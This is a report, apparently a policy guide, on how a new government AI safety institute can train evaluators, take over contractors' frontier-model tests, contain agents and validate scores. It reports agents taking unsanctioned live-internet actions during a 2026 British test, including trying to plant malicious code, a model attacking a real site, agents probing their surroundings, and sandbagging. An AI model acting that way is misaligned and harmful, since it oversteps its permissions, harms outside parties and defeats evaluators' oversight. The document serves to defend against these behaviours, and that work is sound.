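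The Office's outside evaluators are due to finish around the end of 2028. Someone who starts in late 2027 would have only about a year to learn from them, so the Office should fill the evaluation posts first.

Secondment can bring in people who would not leave their jobs permanently. In 2023, two co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined the Taskforce on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. Yarin Gal became the Taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped set up the institute and returned to academia after six months. Six months may cover only one or two major model releases, so an institute should have each secondee train a permanent member of staff from the first week.

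### Exchange agreements

Governments often promise to exchange staff, but the published agreements contain little detail. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two countries said they would set up professional exchanges and secondments, but they gave no numbers, dates or length of stay and left the details to a later memorandum. Canada had not yet said much about its own institute. Britain also offered to share its priority access to a national computing resource for joint research, which would give visiting staff computing power to work with.

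The May 2026 agreement between Britain and Australia will "open the door to staff exchanges", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, but that wording does not commit either country to any. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so most early visitors would probably be Australians learning in London.

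The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) includes exchanges of talent between the two countries' institutes and between non-governmental organisations. It is not legally binding and provides no money, and each country pays its own costs. It doesn't authorise the sharing of classified information, and it leaves intellectual property to separate agreements. The two countries were to write a workplan within 180 days of the memorandum taking effect.

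Under terms like these, a visitor could spend six months helping to build a test, then have no right to use it at their own institute. They might also be excluded from discussions of why the test mattered. Before anyone travels, the institutes should agree in writing which evaluation the visitor will work on, which systems and records they may use, who owns the results and what clearance the work requires. If the work involves an unreleased model, the institutes should also get the developer's consent. There seems to be no public account of how many people have moved under any of these agreements or what they learned.

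### Contractors and retraining

In February 2024, AISI had 23 researchers and more than 20 partner organisations, including companies and non-profits that helped build its tests. The partners quickly gave it expertise in many subjects, but with so many to manage, its researchers probably had limited time to learn from each one. An institute that wants training from its contractors should choose two or three and assign staff to work with them full time.

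Retraining works best when the recruit already has the knowledge that takes longest to acquire. The Alan Turing Institute looks for cybersecurity specialists with practical experience of attacking systems. They need only a working understanding of AI, which the institute expects them to deepen on the job. It accepts professional certificates or equivalent experience in place of a degree. The same approach should suit biologists. University statisticians already know how to analyse the data but need to learn how AI tests go wrong. Civil servants are good candidates to manage security and relations with developers, where experience of government procedure is useful.

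Retraining staff as research engineers or elicitation specialists is riskier, since both jobs require strong programming skills. AISI gives its staff five days off for learning and development, plus an annual stipend. That may be enough to keep an expert up to date, but it is far too little to retrain a policy official as an evaluator.

The best combination for a new institute is probably one or two experienced evaluators on high salaries, each working with two or three retrained specialists. The experienced staff should spend much of their time teaching, even though this means the institute can run fewer tests in its first year.

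### A training sequence

No government seems to have published a curriculum for frontier AI evaluators. The sequence below is the author's synthesis, based on the published tools and how evaluators describe their work.

Trainees begin by reproducing a published evaluation, and AISI's free collection has more than 200. They should start with question sets, which carry little risk of an agent escaping because they give the model no tools. An open-weight model is a good subject because its developer can't change the copy the institute has downloaded. Two trainees should work separately and then explain any difference between their scores and the published one. The cause may be a different prompt, a time limit or a bug, and finding it teaches them more than matching the published score would. Apollo Research, an experienced evaluator, spent three months trying out AISI's software before adopting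 it for all new tests, so newcomers shouldn't expect to master it in two weeks.

Next, the trainees alter the evaluation. They might write 20 new tasks, double the compute limit or translate the questions. Before running the new version, they should write down what they expect to happen. If the score changes from 40% to 55%, they have to work out whether the model performed better or the test became easier. They should also practise elicitation at this stage. An experienced evaluator should read the same transcripts as the trainees and then compare notes with them.

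The third exercise is to test a newly released model against a deadline. The trainees have no published score to aim for, so they must decide for themselves when to stop improving the prompts. They can use a commercially available model, so they don't need special access. Ten working days would roughly match AISI's lightest tier of testing. Everyone on the team should take part, including the security officer and the relations manager, because many of the problems will arise where one person's job ends and another's begins. If possible, an experienced elicitation specialist should then spend two days trying to beat the trainees' best score, since a large improvement would show that they had stopped too soon.

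Finally, the trainees defend their result before outside reviewers, such as a contractor, an evaluator from another institute and a university statistician. The reviewers should have all the transcripts and at least a week to read them. Reviewers might ask the trainees why they excluded six attempts, what the model would have done with twice the time, or what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The organisers can plant a fault in the test beforehand, such as a wrong answer in the marking scheme, and see whether the trainees find it. Trainees who can't answer the reviewers should repeat the exercise on another model before they work on an unreleased one.

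## Taking over the test software, test sets and secure computing

Once an institute's evaluators are trained, they have to get the contractor's test working on the institute's own computers. They also have to check that the scores are right, because a test can produce wrong scores without showing an error message.

Suppose the test covers hacking and has 120 tasks. In each one, an agent looks for a weakness in a small simulated network and writes a short report, which an autograder passes or fails. The contractor says a particular open-weight model passed 54 tasks. All the figures in this example are invented.

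### The four parts of Inspect

The contractor wrote the test in Inspect, the framework that AISI made public in April 2024. Inspect divides an evaluation into four parts, and staff can change one without rewriting the others.

| Part | What it does | In the example | What the free software leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Lists the tasks, each with instructions and a target for the answer | 120 tasks, each with a rubric | The private tasks and rubrics |
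| Solver | Controls how the model works on a task, from one question to a long series of actions | A loop in which the model issues a command, reads the result and tries again, up to a token limit | Prompts and tools tuned to the newest models |
| Scorer | Compares the answer with the target, by matching text or asking another model | An autograder that applies the rubric | The expert marks needed to check the autograder |
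| Sandbox | Runs the model's commands on isolated computers | A few simulated machines for each task | The machines themselves, and the rules on what they may contact |

A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. Developers measure the use of a model in tokens and charge by the token.

When the agent issues a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output to the model. The sandbox limits what the agent can do, but it doesn't hide the tasks from the developer. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, and each request to it includes the task's text.

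Staff can check the installation by running a well-known test from Inspect Evals, the free collection that AISI opened in November 2024. If the score roughly matches the published one, they can move on to the private tasks. If the contractor used other software, staff have to learn it or convert the test to Inspect. Conversion makes sense for an institute with several suppliers, but staff should run both versions on the same model before discarding the old one.

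### From delivery to a first valid result

Staff should install the test on computers with no route to the internet. Before testing a model, they should run the contractor's own solution to each task with a script. If the solutions work for only 111 of the 120 tasks, the other nine are probably broken, perhaps because outside software has changed since the contractor built the simulated machines. Model scores alone would not reveal this, because every model fails a broken task, just as every model might fail a very hard one. If the institute missed the fault, even a perfect model could score no more than 92.5%.

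After repairing the nine tasks, the institute runs the open-weight model that passed 54 of the 120 tasks for the contractor, and it passes 37. That is a drop of 14 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 12 points between two separate samples of 120 tasks, and scores on identical tasks should vary less. A common cause is a lower token limit, which shows in the logs as a group of attempts that all stop at the same token count, often in the middle of useful work.

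Token use varies widely between tests. AISI capped the cyber suite it used to track progress at 2.5 million tokens per task, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Without the cap, success rates would have been too high for AISI to estimate reliably how long a task the models could handle. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens, which is about 29 times the cap.

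With the contractor's limit restored, the model passes 52 tasks, which is close enough to 54. But two errors could have cancelled out, so staff need to read the transcripts of every pass and a similar number of failures. If a pass took a tenth of the usual steps, the agent may have found an answer file the contractor had left on a machine. A failure that ends in an apology is probably a refusal, and one that ends in an error message is probably a crash. AISI offers two free tools for this work. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts, and Transect helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the record.

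Next, the institute checks the autograder by having its own experts mark 100 answers without seeing the autograder's marks. Suppose the experts pass 40, and the autograder agrees with them on 90 of the 100. If the autograder wrongly passed five answers and wrongly failed five, its pass rate is still 40%. If all ten disagreements were wrong passes, its pass rate is 50%, which overstates the model's performance by ten percentage points.

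A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, doesn't reveal the difference. It corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the balanced autograder, chance agreement is 0.52 and kappa is 0.79. For the lenient one, they are 0.50 and 0.80, so the worse autograder gets a slightly higher kappa. An institute should therefore ask for the numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails as well as an agreement score.

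A common fault in autograders is favouring long, confident answers. Staff can detect it by sorting the autograder's disagreements with the experts by answer length and checking whether most of the wrong passes are among the longest answers. They can fix it by stating in the rubric what a correct answer must contain and which alternatives are acceptable, then adjusting the autograder's prompt and checking it on fresh answers. AISI also refines its grading prompts over several rounds. The institute should repeat the check for each new model, since a model that writes differently may expose a different weakness. If the experts often disagree with one another, the rubric needs clarifying before anyone can judge the autograder.

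The institute should also check the contractor's human baseline. If the contractor reports that security professionals passed 60% of the tasks, the institute should find out how long they had, whether they could use the internet, and whether they had any reason to try hard. Participants with little incentive tend to leave answers blank or give up within minutes, which shows in the time records. The institute could give ten of the tasks to each of three experts of similar skill, under the original conditions. If they pass 27 of the 30 attempts, the baseline is probably too low, and a model that beats it may still be worse than a professional who is trying. The same autograder should mark the human and model answers mixed together, to reveal any bias towards long answers.

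All of this work has used an old model, and the institute has to repeat the elicitation for a new one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves that a model has the capability, so the score is a lower bound on what it can do. The typical mistake is to reuse the settings that suited the previous model. Staff should suspect this when the new model does better on other tests but not on this one, or when many of its attempts end in badly formed commands.

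In the example, the institute could use 30 tasks for tuning and keep the other 90 for scoring. AISI approves its methods before it receives a model but leaves the final prompts and settings open, so staff can adapt them to the model without changing what counts as success. If time is short, the institute can use AISI's free tool optstop to direct further attempts to the tasks where the estimate is still uncertain.

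Finally, staff lock the settings, run the 90 scoring tasks, and check a sample of the transcripts and marks. The first valid result might be 49 passes, or 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 65%. The report should also give the settings and the number of refusals and crashes.

The institute should also record the software version, the configuration and the approver of each run. The *SC Media* commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* calls such a record a "receipt". The institute will need it if someone finds a fault months later. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Without good records, an institute might have to discard all its results from the period in question, because it couldn't tell which runs the fault had affected.

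### Keeping private tests private

A new institute can start with much the same software as an experienced one, but it can't download the private tasks. AISI reported in its first-year review that building its test suites had taken "thousands of hours". Rubrics are easy to copy, but new markers also need the original experts' notes on borderline answers. Without those notes, a rubric that gives half marks for a partly correct method will produce different scores. Elicitation skill has to come from the institute's own staff.

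If a developer trains a model on a private test, even by accident, the model may reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the problems. A developer might also train a model to refuse those particular questions, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

Each additional holder of the test makes a leak more likely. An employee might post the tasks on a website where developers collect training data, publish too many examples in a paper, or reuse them in data for a commercial customer. If each holder independently has a 5% chance per year of leaking the tasks, the chance of a leak within three years is 14% with one holder and 60% with six. The 5% is a guess, but the comparison shows why an institute shouldn't give every partner a full copy.

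Running a test can also expose its questions. Scale AI and the American centre produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so it was important to withhold the data. Scale has run about 30 frontier models on the questions, and any developer that hosted its own model could have logged them. AISI wants evaluators to have guarantees against such logging.

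An institute can detect some leaks by putting a unique string of random characters in every file. Developers can use the string to filter the files out of their training data, and a model that can complete it was probably trained on a copy. Giving each holder a different string helps identify the source of a leak.

The institute can also write 40 reserve tasks and keep them in-house until they are needed. Staff first run them on several open-weight models on the institute's own computers to check that they are about as hard as the 120 in use. If a new closed model then passes 80% of the old tasks but only 50% of the reserve tasks, the old tasks have most likely leaked. Running that test sends the reserve tasks to the model's developer, so the institute then has to write new ones.

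### What the computing has to provide

An institute can test a closed model without a large data centre, because the developer's servers usually do the heavy computing. It does need a large enough usage allowance. Five attempts at each of the 120 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 1.5 billion tokens. That would cost about $3,400 at the rate implied by GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. If each attempt instead used as many tokens as that run, the total cost would be about $100,000.

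Time may be scarcer than money. If the developer allowed 20 attempts to run at once and each took 15.4 hours, as the Zero Energy run did, the 600 attempts would take about 19 days. An institute with a four-week testing window should agree on a higher limit in advance or plan fewer attempts.

OpenAI estimates that its live monitoring of agents adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's system reads a model's internal activity, which outside testers usually can't see. An institute would have to monitor commands, network traffic and any reasoning it could read, so the extra computing it needs may differ.

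To run open-weight models itself, the institute needs its own advanced chips or secure rented ones. It must also protect whatever its staff make. AISI points out that evaluators may produce a system more dangerous than the one they received, for example by training a model to drop its refusals. The institute should guard such a model at least as carefully as the original.

Developers' confidential material needs similar protection. AISI regularly has specialists try to break into its development systems. In July 2026 it also described using frontier models to search its research platform for configuration errors.

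If an institute tests one company's unreleased model using an autograder on a rival's servers, the rival receives the unreleased model's answers. The institute can avoid this by running an open-weight autograder on its own computers. This also keeps marks from changing because a company has updated the model used as the autograder.

Agents can also learn about their surroundings. AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and found that it could identify the institute by name and reconstruct a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI warns that an agent that learns this much could pass sensitive information to outside services.

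Tests that draw on secret threat information need a classified facility, with cleared staff and computers on a separate network. The institute can easily copy an open-weight model onto such a network. The developer of a closed model has to install it there or offer it through a cloud service that the government has approved for secret information. If the developer does neither, the institute can write the secret scenarios inside the facility and give the model harmless substitute tasks outside it. AISI cautions that evaluators need to validate such substitutes carefully with experts. Most tests don't need a classified facility, so a small institute could borrow one from its country's defence or intelligence services.

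### The British incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that evaluators had run a cyber challenge 122 times in total across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

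The 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the same rate can't be assumed for other tests. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. The agents had not broken out of their sandbox. AISI had judged the risk of this setup acceptable for earlier models and acknowledged that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond what it was allowed to do. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even with proper instructions.

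The delay in detection should worry smaller institutes most. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it three days later through its general security monitoring. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

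AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, about two months after the discovery, it announced in *AISI's Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring, and changed how it designed tests and their environments. It described these changes as the first phase of the work.

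### Containing a test before running it

AISI had far more staff than most institutes, and its own security team, yet the behaviour continued for three days. An institute that has just received its first agent test from a contractor might take longer to notice, or might never notice. Before it runs that test, it should prove that it can contain and stop an agent. Until then, it can run question sets in which the model has no tools.

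Two governments have since published guidance on this. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), advises testers to issue passwords and keys that expire quickly, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and work out how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions. It warns against relying only on the model's instructions or built-in safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes American guidance from October 2026, which recommends giving agents the least access they need, using each set of test machines only once, and blocking outside addresses not on an approved list. The American guidance also advises testers to expect agents to find mistakes in the set-up, and to start or resume testing only after a structured risk assessment that satisfies the organisation's leaders.

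An institute can check much of this without a dangerous model. A staff member writes a harmless script that tries to contact a computer the institute owns but has not put on the approved list. The network should block the attempt and alert the person on duty, who then stops the run and disconnects the machines while a colleague times the response. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show that the alert is false within another 30 minutes. A small institute may not have anyone available overnight to meet such a target, so its system should stop the run automatically or staff should run risky tests only during working hours.

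In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did in its simulations. An institute could run a similar test in a fully isolated environment before deciding how much freedom to give a model in other tests.

Leaving agent tests with a contractor is not necessarily safer, because contractors make mistakes too. SC Media describes an OpenAI evaluation with the security firm Irregular in which a supposedly isolated environment could reach the public internet. The target's made-up name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. A government that receives a test from such a contractor could receive the fault with it, so staff should check the network limits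 themselves rather than rely on the contractor's description.

Tighter containment can make a test less realistic. An attacker can download tools and look things up, and a model that can do neither may score lower than it would in practice. The institute can reduce this problem by putting copies of common tools and documentation inside the sandbox. It should also rerun at least one older model under the new limits, because a contractor's earlier scores may come from agents that had internet access. Without that comparison, staff could mistake the effect of the restrictions for a difference between the models.

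## Handing over in stages and checking each stage

After an institute has installed a contractor's test and shown that it can contain it, someone still has to decide when to trust the institute's own results. If the institute began testing alone as soon as the contractor left, nobody could tell whether a low score came from a weak model or an inexperienced team. Handing over in stages avoids this because both teams test the same model for a time and can compare their results.

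The author reconstructed the five stages below from cases, and they are not a published standard. The main cases are two British and American tests in late 2024, the International Network's joint exercises, and a later exercise by Singapore and South Korea. None of them was a handover, so the numbers in the table are the author's suggestions.

### The five stages

| Stage | Who answers for the result | What the institute must show before moving on | What sends the work back |
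|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The contractor | Staff read 20 unfamiliar transcripts and correctly explain at least 18 of the outcomes | Staff who can't do this observe another test |
| Run parts | The contractor, except for the parts the institute runs | Staff reproduce an old score, pass a containment drill and agree with the contractor on at least 90% of marks | A containment failure, or a wrong score that staff can't explain, means observing again |
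| Parallel run | Each team for its own result; the government uses the contractor's | On two models, the scores differ by less than an agreed margin and staff can explain the disagreements | A gap caused by the institute's tools or prompts means practising that part again with the contractor |
| Lead with outside review | The institute | Reviewers find no error that would change the conclusion in two tests running, and the team passes three readiness checks | An error that would have changed the conclusion means another parallel run |
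| Test alone | The institute | Nothing more, as long as the conditions above still hold | Losing key staff, meeting a new kind of model, or an outside team getting a much higher score means a return to outside review |

Observers should write down their own explanation of each result before they read the contractor's. Otherwise they will probably find the contractor's explanation obvious and overestimate how much they have learned.

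When the institute starts running parts of the test, it makes sense to begin with marking, then take over the target computers, and leave elicitation until last. Staff can check their marks against an expert's, but they can't tell from a low score alone whether the prompt was weak or the model lacked the ability.

In the parallel run, the contractor and the institute test the same model separately and then compare results. Neither team should see the other's scores before submitting its own. The developer also has to agree to two sets of tests and allow enough use of the model for both.

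Each type of test should go through the stages separately. An institute might lead its cyber tests while still observing the biological ones. A panel with at least one member from outside both organisations could decide when to move to the next stage, using conditions set in advance in the contract. Neither team should decide alone, because the contractor may earn more from a slow handover and the institute's head may want to announce a fast one.

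### The British and American tests of 2024

In late 2024 UK AISI and US AISI tested two models before their public release. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assessed in four areas (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

| Area | American tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 40 public challenges from a collection called Cybench | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
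| Biology | Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research | Findings not published |
| Software and AI development | 9 machine-learning problems | 14 families of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR's |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests, with public methods of getting round refusals | Four sets of requests, with public and private methods |

The other model was OpenAI's o1, which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested in all these areas except safeguards. The institutes discussed methods and findings, but each ran its own tests, which is why MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks.

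The hacking results show why such an arrangement can't serve as a parallel run. Both institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. o1 beat Claude by ten points on the American challenges (45% to 35%) but trailed it by 11 points on the easiest British ones (79% to 90%).

Neither institute necessarily made a mistake. They used different challenges, and the three American challenges that only o1 solved were all about cryptography. The samples were also small, so the British gap amounts to about three challenges. But if one institute had been learning from the other, nobody could have used these scores to judge its progress.

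Two American results for the same model make a more useful comparison. The US institute scored Claude at 32.5% on Cybench in its November report and 35% in December. That is a difference of only one challenge, but Claude's average success rate per attempt also rose, from 26.5% to 29.8%. The institutes had modified their test software to handle o1. That may have helped Claude too, or the rise may have been chance. A contractor should therefore run its own test at least twice before the institute tries to match its score. If the contractor's score varies by three points between runs, the institute can't be expected to match it more closely than that.

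Both institutes practised on separate development tasks before running the full tests, but still found faults afterwards. In the Claude test, one of AISI's programming tools kept timing out, and the agent had trouble finding the name of its target computer. Fixing both problems raised the scores. AISI also found correct answers that its software had rejected because of their format. In the software tests, some tasks had fewer attempts than planned, and the label "incomplete" covered both technical faults and failures by the model.

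The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their software, ran the full tests and found that some problems remained, so they went back to the development tasks and then reran everything. Even the published report gives conflicting scores for o1 on the second-easiest British challenges, with 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results.

A new institute should have to show that it can find the faults in a test, fix them without tuning its software on the tasks it will score, and report any that remain. Requiring it to complete a test without faults would be unreasonable if experienced teams have this much trouble. Outside review could follow the example of the o1 test, in which cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts alongside the American institute's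 own experts and commented on how difficult and realistic the challenges were.

The next joint evaluation with the American centre that AISI lists on its blog is from July 2026. It found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. An institute that can do every part of an evaluation may still be unable to test alone if it can't get access to the model. AISI, for example, had no access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it.

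### The International Network's exercises

The Network's joint exercises divide the work more finely. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the third exercise, the July 2025 round on agents, with contributions from Australia, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The nine participants listed in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* do not include the United States.

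These exercises are good practice for an institute that is starting to run parts of a test. But taking part is weak evidence that an institute is ready unless it can say what it did.

Singapore and South Korea followed up on a finding from the 2025 exercise that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. Their follow-up is the closest of these cases to a parallel run. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and personal tasks, six from each country. In one, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and circulate a summary of the previous meeting without revealing that its own side was considering suing.

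Both institutes tested the same three models on all 12 tasks, ten times each. They used the same scoring criteria and the same autograder, a fourth model, but each built its own test environment. The table shows the share of runs in which a model met every criterion for both accuracy and safety.

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
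| Singapore's | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23 points. Model B handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of South Korea's, so the gap came almost entirely from how well it completed the tasks.

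The paper lists several differences that might explain this. South Korea built its environment on Inspect, while Singapore used its own software. Singapore's agent talked directly to a simulated user, but South Korea's had to call a tool to ask the user a question. The limits on run length also differed in a way that makes them hard to compare. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of any of these differences, because the institutes treated them as part of their design.

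For a handover, the institute would need to know what caused the difference in scores. It could rerun Model B in South Korea's environment, changing only the method of reaching the user. If the score rose from 35% to about 58%, the method would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the institute would restore the original method and change something else.

Rules for counting unfinished runs can also create or hide a difference between two institutes' scores. On South Korea's tasks, Singapore left out 17 runs that didn't finish within the limit. If it had counted them as failures, Model A would have scored 20% at both institutes. Two teams in a parallel run should agree on such rules before they start.

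### A parallel run on 200 tasks

Suppose a contractor and an institute test the same version of a model on the same 200 hacking tasks, with one attempt per task and the same limits. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Institute succeeds | Institute fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor succeeds | 96 | 28 | 124 |
| Contractor fails | 6 | 70 | 76 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

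The contractor scores 124 out of 200, or 62%, and the institute scores 102, or 51%. Because both teams used the same tasks, the difference depends only on the 34 tasks where their results differed:

difference = (28 − 6) / 200 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points

The standard error measures how much this difference would vary by chance if the teams used other tasks of the same kind:

standard error = √[(28 + 6) − (28 − 6)² / 200] / 200 = √31.58 / 200 ≈ 0.028

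The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 5.5 to 16.5 points. If the statistician had treated the paired scores as two separate samples, the interval would have been about 1 to 21 points.

McNemar's test asks whether the 34 disagreements could plausibly have split this unevenly by chance. If the teams were equally good at getting the model to succeed, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the split should be about 17 to 17. The test statistic is:

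(28 − 6)² / (28 + 6) = 484 / 34 ≈ 14.2

If the teams were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a split as uneven as 28 to 6 would occur in about two of every 10,000 such trials.

The most likely explanation is that the institute's elicitation is weaker. Both teams tested the same model, so its ability can't account for the gap. If the contractor's successes are genuine, the model could do the 28 tasks and the institute failed to elicit that ability. The gap could matter, because if the threshold for expert red teaming were 55%, only the contractor's result would trigger it.

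The institute should first rule out two other explanations. The contractor's autograder may be too lenient, which the teams can check by marking each other's answers. The contractor may also have tuned its prompts on some of the 200 tasks, which its elicitation records should show.

Staff should then read both transcripts for each of the 28 tasks that only the contractor's agent completed, looking for the first point where the two agents did something different. Suppose they find the following:

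- In 14 tasks, the institute's software cut off a long output and the agent missed what it needed.
- In 4, the institute's agent used up its limit repeating a command that had failed.
- In 4, the contractor's autograder had passed an incomplete answer.
- In 6, the institute's agent simply tried a less promising approach.

The first group points to a fault the institute can fix. The last group may well be due to chance, since the institute's agent also succeeded on six tasks where the contractor's failed. Staff should read those six next, because they may show something the institute does better.

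After the fix, the institute needs new tasks, because its staff have read the transcripts for the old ones and a better score might only mean that they had tuned the software to those tasks. The contractor should therefore hold back enough tasks for a second parallel run.

Until the gap closes, the government can combine both results. At least one team succeeded on 130 of the 200 tasks, or 65%. Without the four incomplete answers, the figure is 126, or 63%. The combined score is a better indication of what the model can do than the institute's score, but it comes from two attempts per task, so it isn't comparable with single-attempt scores for older models.

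The interval is wider when there are fewer tasks. With 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, and the same proportions, it would run from about −1 to 23 points. An institute could then claim that the difference was not statistically significant, even though it might be 20 points behind. It should therefore move to the next stage only if the whole interval lies within an agreed margin, such as ten points in either direction. With 200 tasks and about as many disagreements as in the example, the institute could meet this condition if its score was within about four points of the contractor's.

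### Why matching scores are not enough

Even if the institute fixes its software and also scores 62%, both teams may be making the same mistake. For example, if the contractor left an answer file on the target computers for 20 of the tasks, both agents might find it, and both teams would report 62% when the model properly solved only 52%. McNemar's test can't detect this because it uses only the tasks on which the teams disagree. The risk is high in a handover because the institute has inherited the contractor's tasks, marking scheme and habits.

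Two teams can also get the same score while finding quite different strengths in the model. For example, each could succeed on 124 tasks, including 30 that the other failed. They would disagree on 60 tasks, yet the test statistic would be zero. The results of the parallel run should include the number of disagreements as well as the scores.

In the Singapore and South Korea exercise, for example, the two institutes' overall results for Model C on South Korea's tasks were less than a point apart. But in South Korea's runs, 19.1% of the safety criteria didn't apply because the agent never reached the relevant step, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. If an agent fails before it opens a confidential file, the run provides little evidence about whether it would have leaked the file.

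Baek and colleagues also describe an error made by a shared autograder. An agent was supposed to summarise reports of software problems and remove any sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The autograder passed it as safe. A human reviewer pointed out that the agent had never seen the sensitive data, so the run hadn't tested its ability to remove it. Both institutes used the same model to mark the answers, so both could have made this mistake and taken each other's scores as confirmation. They caught it because people had checked a tenth of the runs.

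Staff should therefore read some transcripts from tasks on which both teams agree, perhaps 20 that both agents completed, to look for shortcuts, and 20 that both failed, to look for tasks that nobody could complete. When the model failed tasks in the Claude test, an AISI evaluator gave it increasingly specific hints, or stepped in when it got stuck, to find out how much help it needed. In one case the model could find two of three weaknesses in a system but couldn't exploit the one that mattered most, even with hints. If a model still fails when it has the full solution, the task may be broken.

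The institute also needs to compare itself with people who have never worked with its contractor. It could ask another institute to write and mark 30 new tasks. Public rankings are cheaper. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that its agents placed it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants. A high ranking is evidence that a team can build agents well, but not that it can judge whether a model is dangerous.

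### Three readiness checks

Before the institute tests alone, its team should pass three checks that a comparison of scores can't replace. Someone outside the team should design the checks, and they should use models that are already public so that a deliberate error can't affect a real decision.

The first is a search for planted faults. The organiser hides several faults in a working test without telling the team how many there are. The problems that AISI found in 2024 would make good examples, because they caught out an experienced team:

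- a tool that times out without a clear error message
- a computer name that the agent needs but can't find
- correct answers that the software rejects because of their format
- a label that doesn't distinguish crashes from failures by the model

The organiser could add two more faults, a wrong answer in the marking scheme and an answer file left on a target computer, for a total of six. Planting only one fault would be a weak check, because a team that catches half of all faults would pass half the time. If passing requires finding at least five of the six, that team would pass only about 11% of the time, while a team that catches nine faults in ten would pass about 89% of the time. These figures assume that finding one fault doesn't make the others easier to find. The organiser should also include a test with no planted faults, to see whether the team raises false alarms.

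The second check uses an unfamiliar model, preferably from a developer whose models the team has never tested. An unfamiliar model can require changes to software that worked with other models, as the early version of o1 did when it needed new prompts and ways to recover from errors. The team tests the model without help, and the contractor then tests it separately. The team passes if its score is within the margin of the contractor's score used in the parallel run and it has identified the model's main technical problems itself.

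A harder version uses a model that hides its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The contractor could train an open-weight model to do badly on hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, then see whether the team becomes suspicious. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a similar exercise that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. These methods are still developing, so an institute that fails this version should still advance, but it should report low scores more cautiously.

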